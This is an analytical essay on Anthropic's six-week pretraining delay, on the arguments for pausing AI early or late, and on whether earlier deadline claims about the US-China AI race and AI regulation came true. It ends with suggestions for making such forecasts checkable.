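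The estimate of two or three days measures only how far the delay postpones dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's stated aims were better security and better alignment, and it could achieve both without changing when those capabilities arrive. If the six weeks prevented someone from stealing the model, they would be worth far more than a three-day postponement. The estimate shows that outsiders should judge the delay by what Anthropic fixed before January rather than by its length.

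### Using up a lead now or later

*Slowing AI* argues that a leading company that slows down now uses up its lead and so gives up the chance to slow down later. Government policies are different, because a country that has slowed AI once probably finds it easier to do so again. A ban on training runs above a certain size would hold back the leaders while others caught up, whereas a higher price for computing power would slow every company to a similar degree.

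The AI Futures Project would rather slow AI progress late than early. Its *How to pace the US frontier* argues that going too fast is more dangerous near the end, when more capable AI can also help with alignment and government. A rule that fixes the share of computing power available for capability research would add most of its extra time too early. If companies could use only models at least nine months old for AI research, progress would be faster at low levels of capability and slower at high ones, which is closer to what the group wants.

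But the group also gives a reason to slow down early. If companies can't protect their models well, each improvement soon helps their competitors, and waiting while models are less capable leaves those competitors less to steal or copy. Anthropic's delay fits this reasoning because it was partly meant to improve security before a more valuable model existed.

Whether a company should save a pause for later depends heavily on whether it will actually pause then. Suppose a month of safety work would reduce the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points if done now and by six if done near the end. Saving the month is better only if there is more than a one-in-three chance that the company will stop later. A rival might have caught up by then, the company might not recognise the moment, or its investors might object. People who recommend a late pause seldom give a figure for the chance that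 the company will stop.

Decker (2026), in *Three Points on AI Safety*, argues that careful companies should keep their lead, because only companies that are ahead have room to spend more on monitoring or to stop when something looks wrong. If they paused now, he writes, companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take bigger risks. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, so he has less reason to hurry a pause than people who fear it could happen sooner. The AI company Mechanize sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent.

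In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) suggests how a company could pause now without giving up its whole lead. The company would stop capability research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if its rivals didn't follow. If it gave them two months to respond, it would risk about two months of its lead. Irving acknowledges that this would be difficult, because the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were responding, and companies don't usually act on such evidence.

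Lifland's group now wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious about negotiating. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. This is compatible with the group's preference for slowing down late, because an international agreement would make a long pause possible near the end, which no company's lead over its competitors could do.

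A more modest reason to act early is that companies also need practice, which is partly why Lifland likes the 14-day wait. A company that has never kept a new model from its own researchers for two weeks is unlikely to manage three months during a crisis.

### Too little, too convenient or too dangerous

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks Anthropic has offered almost nothing. He had earlier compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After the November essay, he thought slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison. He calculated that a 14-day wait for each of six more generations of Claude would gain at most 84 days, and only if all progress stopped during the waits. By Gould and Bostock's estimate, the gain would be less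 than half that.

He also objects that Amodei wouldn't adopt the 60- to 90-day wait unless competitors had to do the same. In his view, a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever its rivals do. RogerDearnaley defended Anthropic in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). He argued that Anthropic shouldn't stop alone if things have about an 80 per cent chance of going well when it goes fast, but only 60 per cent when somebody else does.

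The comparison probably overstates the value of Anthropic's participation. If Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of finishing first, taking part raises the chance of success from 60 per cent to about 67. If its presence also speeds up the race, and that lowers every company's chance of success by seven percentage points, the gain disappears. Nobody knows whether the true reduction is larger or smaller, but Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field.

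Other critics think the essays serve Anthropic's interests. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but observes that it didn't lead him to postpone the company's stock market listing. Karpf thinks all the September proposals benefit Anthropic, which was already winning. He also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent. Bank supervisors get their power from the law, while evaluators who sit beside much better-paid Anthropic staff might soon apply for jobs there.

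The November essay partly answers this objection, since Amodei now wants the law to require embedded evaluators and testing by the government or licensed outsiders. He also opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm. These rules would bind Anthropic too, although a company that already follows them would spend less to comply than its rivals.

It is harder to rule out that the delay was convenient. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages anyway. A third replied that somebody inside would probably expose such a deception. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's share price rose about 8 per cent in early trading after the announcement, so investors evidently didn't expect the delay to cost much. That is weak evidence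 about Amodei's motives, because investors may also like a company that takes care. The evaluators Anthropic has let in could settle the question by publishing what its chips were used for in November and December.

The opposite criticism is that slowing down endangers the American lead over China. Amodei wants to protect that lead with the export controls he has long supported. Mowshowitz agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. The AI Futures Project adds that slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less to copy.

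Those replies work better for a delay of weeks than for one of years. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. The six-week delay poses little danger to the lead if the estimate that it slows Anthropic's progress by two or three days is even roughly right. Anyone who believes the delay gives China a real opportunity has to believe it slows Anthropic much more than that, in which case it also gains more time for safety than Häggström allows.

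## How earlier deadline claims turned out

Nobody can check Anthropic's scenarios for 2028 yet, but the dates in some older claims have passed. A window may have closed as predicted, or it may have stayed open, possibly because people acted on the warning. Some claims are too vague to judge.

### The American lead since 2017

Eric Schmidt, who later co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, was chairman of Google's parent company in November 2017 when he said America's lead in AI would continue "over the next five years" before China caught up "extremely quickly" (*Eric Schmidt says America needs to ‘get its act together’*, 2017). In February 2021 he told a Senate hearing that the United States was one or two years ahead (*Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt stresses ‘urgency’ in countering China on artificial intelligence*, South China Morning Post). That spring he expected China to catch up in "a few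 years, not five years" (*Tech giant Eric Schmidt warns China is catching up to U.S*, CBS News).

By then he was chairing the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had set up. NSCAI's *Final Report*, published in March 2021, was more cautious than he had been. It said China had the ability and ambition to overtake the United States "in the next decade if current trends do not change". The headline of Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021) was stronger, predicting dominance and omitting the ten-year timeframe.

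Schmidt's five-year deadline passed in spring 2026 without China catching up overall. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model the US government's testers had assessed, and they put it about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The gap was clearer in July, when UK AISI and CAISI tested whether models could attack the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The best American models ran their own code on the target in an average of 20 of 41 tasks, while the Chinese model Kimi K3 did so in none. But Kimi K3 had beaten American models at front-end coding, so someone using that measure could say Schmidt was off by only a few months.

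The commission's decade lasts until 2031. If the American lead was 12 months in early 2021 and eight months in April 2026, a straight line through those figures reaches zero in 2036. If the lead was 24 months at the start, the line reaches zero in late 2028. Schmidt's estimate of "one or two years" is therefore too imprecise to show whether the commission is on course to be right. DW, the German broadcaster, wrote in the summer of 2026 that China had once been up to five years behind, which would imply that it was catching up much faster.

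The commission's demands were far more precise than its warning. It wanted the government to spend $32 billion a year on non-military AI research by 2026, prepare the armed forces for AI by 2025, keep the country two generations ahead of China in chips, and tighten export controls. The government did some of this. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes the CHIPS and Science Act, which supported American chipmaking, and the export controls of October 2022, tightened in 2023 and 2024. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, but the commission had wanted a fivefold increase.

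So the trends did change, at least partly in the way the commission asked, and the lead may have survived because of that. Some evidence for this is that China is much further behind in computing power, which the controls targeted, than in the quality of its models. But the lead in models seems to have shrunk while the controls were in force, and nobody knows how much faster it would have shrunk without them.

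### A pause with no closing date

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that has gathered more than 31,000 signatures. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't do so quickly. The six months was the minimum length of the pause, though people sometimes remember it as a deadline.

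The letter gives no date after which a pause would be too late. It comes closest in quoting OpenAI's remark that developers might "at some point" need to agree to limit the growth of computing power, and replying that "that point is now". It also calls for a verifiable pause without explaining how to verify it, as Fortune (2023) noted.

No general pause followed. On the hardest part of a widely used science test, the best score rose from 38.8 per cent in November 2023 to 77.3 per cent ten months later. The chance to pause in time may well have gone if the signatories meant that companies had to stop before models reached some level of ability. If they meant that companies would soon be unable to slow down at all, the partial pauses of 2026 are evidence against that claim. Amodei later took the view that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much, which suggests that little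 was lost by not pausing then. But the signatories could answer that they also wanted time to build regulators and auditors.

### Anthropic's eighteen months

The deadline in Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation*, published at the end of October 2024, is easier to check. Anthropic said governments "should urgently take action on AI policy in the next eighteen months", or by the end of April 2026, because the window for "proactive risk prevention" was closing fast. It wanted simple laws that would make companies publish their safety policies and test results and give them reasons to adopt effective safeguards. It preferred a federal law, with state laws as a backstop.

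In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* listed the transparency laws Anthropic had helped to pass in California, New York and Illinois. He was still calling for a federal standard, and he thought governments' early actions were "at least a year out of step" with the technology.

The danger appeared almost exactly when predicted. Anthropic's Mythos Preview came out in April 2026, the eighteenth month, and Amodei said the model proved that AI now posed very real risks to cybersecurity. No American law at the time let the government block the release of a model that failed independent safety tests, a power he later requested. The window for setting binding rules on cyberattacks in advance had therefore closed. It may still have been open for biological weapons, since he wrote only that those risks "may soon follow".

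Missing the window did less harm than it might have, at least at first. Anthropic chose to limit access to Mythos Preview, and defenders used it to repair software. The 2024 post had also predicted that delay might lead to "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation", but the voluntary White House Accord, whatever its faults, hardly fits that description.

Amodei's essay also gives a reason to doubt that the window was ever wide. He recalls that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so detailed laws might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. The post asked for some disclosure requirements and some safety standards. If Amodei is right, it would have been useful for governments to hurry to require disclosure in 2024, but wise to wait before writing safety standards.

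A plain forecast in the same post was fairly accurate. Anthropic said it had warned about a year earlier that AI might pose real risks in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons within two to three years, meaning between late 2025 and late 2026. The forecast was right about cybersecurity, but in June Amodei was describing the biological risks as still to come.

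Most claims from 2025 are harder to judge. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes OpenAI telling the White House that year that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". That date is still years away, and the claim is about determination, so it could be true even if China never overtakes the United States. The date probably comes from a 2017 Chinese government plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030.

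| Claim | When the window would close | What people did | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt, 2017: American lead | Soon after November 2022 | Chip controls from October 2022 | Stayed open, but narrower |
| Schmidt, 2021: American lead | Before spring 2026 | Chip controls, support for chipmaking, more military spending on AI | Stayed open, perhaps because of action |
| NSCAI, 2021: American lead | By 2031, if trends didn't change | The same | Not yet due |
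| Future of Life Institute, 2023: chance to pause | No date | No general pause | Too vague to judge |
| Anthropic, 2024: chance to prevent risks in advance | End of April 2026 | Transparency laws in three states | Closed for binding rules on cyberattacks, possibly open for other risks |

### Warnings that change the outcome

A warning that works can look false afterwards because the window stays open. Suppose a warning is equally likely to be right or wrong. If it is right, the window has a 10 per cent chance of staying open when nobody acts and an 80 per cent chance when people do. If it is wrong, the window stays open either way. When people ignore the warning and the window stays open, the chance that the warning was right falls from 50 to about 9 per cent. When people heed it and the window stays open, that chance falls only to about 44 per cent.

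This protects careful forecasters from unfair blame, but it also protects bad ones, since anyone whose predicted disaster doesn't happen can say that the precautions worked. The way to tell them apart is to check whether the precautions had the earlier effects they needed to have. *U.S. Technological Containment* finds that the chip controls made AI development in China more expensive and less certain, which was necessary for preserving the U.S. lead. If Chinese companies had kept buying all the chips they wanted, nobody could have credited the controls with preserving it.

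Warnings of a race can also help cause one. Rendall and colleagues note that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to if talk of a race takes hold. Transformer describes a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just as the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about a race for dominance made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety rules. If China starts to race, those who warned of it will seem to have been right.

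### Who gained from urgency

The commission's 15 members included executives from Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon, which all sell computing services to governments. Its report called for closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI suppliers. Schmidt told CBS News that the report's claims rested partly on classified evidence. That may have made them more accurate, but the public couldn't check them, as with the missile gap. Rendall and colleagues think the technology industry's lobbying resembles earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats.

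Transformer also reports on the financial interests involved. The data company Palantir and Scale AI, which both urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, won military contracts worth up to $10 billion and $249 million respectively. Leopold Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund shortly after publishing *Situational Awareness*, and it now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, invested mainly in energy, chips and data centres. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned a Californian safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

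*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses often invoked rivalry between countries. It also found that the witnesses linked lightly regulated AI to American values, and that several senators then repeated this link. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

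Companies have used the AI race between America and China to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic cites it as a reason to keep advanced chips from China, while Nvidia, which makes them, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke write in The Wire China that AI companies have also used it to ask for energy infrastructure, access to copyrighted data and an end to state regulation. Someone convinced that time is short still has to work out which of these policies, if any, would help.

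People who worry about safety have interests of their own. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded two of the research groups that shaped the Biden administration's thinking on AI and China, and paid for a programme that placed AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. The foundation also has close links with Anthropic. When Anthropic called for binding rules in June 2026, it was preparing to sell shares and fighting the Pentagon in court for blacklisting it as a supplier, while Congress was negotiating over whether to override state AI laws, according to TNW's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

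The critics also have a stake in the debate. Transformer's main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, as the article discloses. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance for a living, co-wrote the research behind that article, so the article and his essay in The Wire China shouldn't count as independent findings.

A claim can be true even if the person making it stands to gain from it, but that interest is a reason to look for evidence from someone who doesn't share it. In 2017 Sam Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official decided it was a sales pitch. The better reason to doubt the claim is that Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of such a project eight years later. Anthropic also stood to gain if people took its claims about cyberattacks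 seriously, and those claims were right.

### Making a deadline claim checkable

A deadline claim needs a date, an indicator and a stated fallback. Schmidt gave rough dates but never said what "catching up" meant. A checkable version might be that by the end of 2027 the best Chinese model will be less than two months behind the best American one on the US government's overall measure. The fallback would cover what America would still have if that happened and what the claimant would then advise. Without it, a reader can't tell whether the window closing would be a disaster or a nuisance. Of those who made the claims above, Anthropic came closest to stating a fallback when it described the bad laws that delay might bring.

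Because warnings can change what happens, the claimant should give two probabilities, such as a 70 per cent chance that the window closes if the government does nothing and a 30 per cent chance if it does what they ask. The difference shows how much they think their proposal would achieve. "If current trends do not change" would be a fair condition if the commission had named the trends, but it didn't, so almost any later event could count as a change.

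One miss proves little, since a forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance that a window will close should be wrong three times in ten. But if such forecasts were sound and nobody acted on the warnings, five separate windows would all stay open only about one time in 400. To count the misses, somebody has to keep the original wording, and the forecaster has to say how the last deadline turned out before announcing another.

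When nobody can honestly name a date, a policy can depend on an event instead. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, applies stricter safeguards once a model reaches a defined level of ability, whenever that happens. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* similarly calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. This avoids a false deadline, but the summary of the demand doesn't specify who would decide that scientists agree or how much public support is enough. A test score is easier to check, provided that someone other than the developer runs the test.
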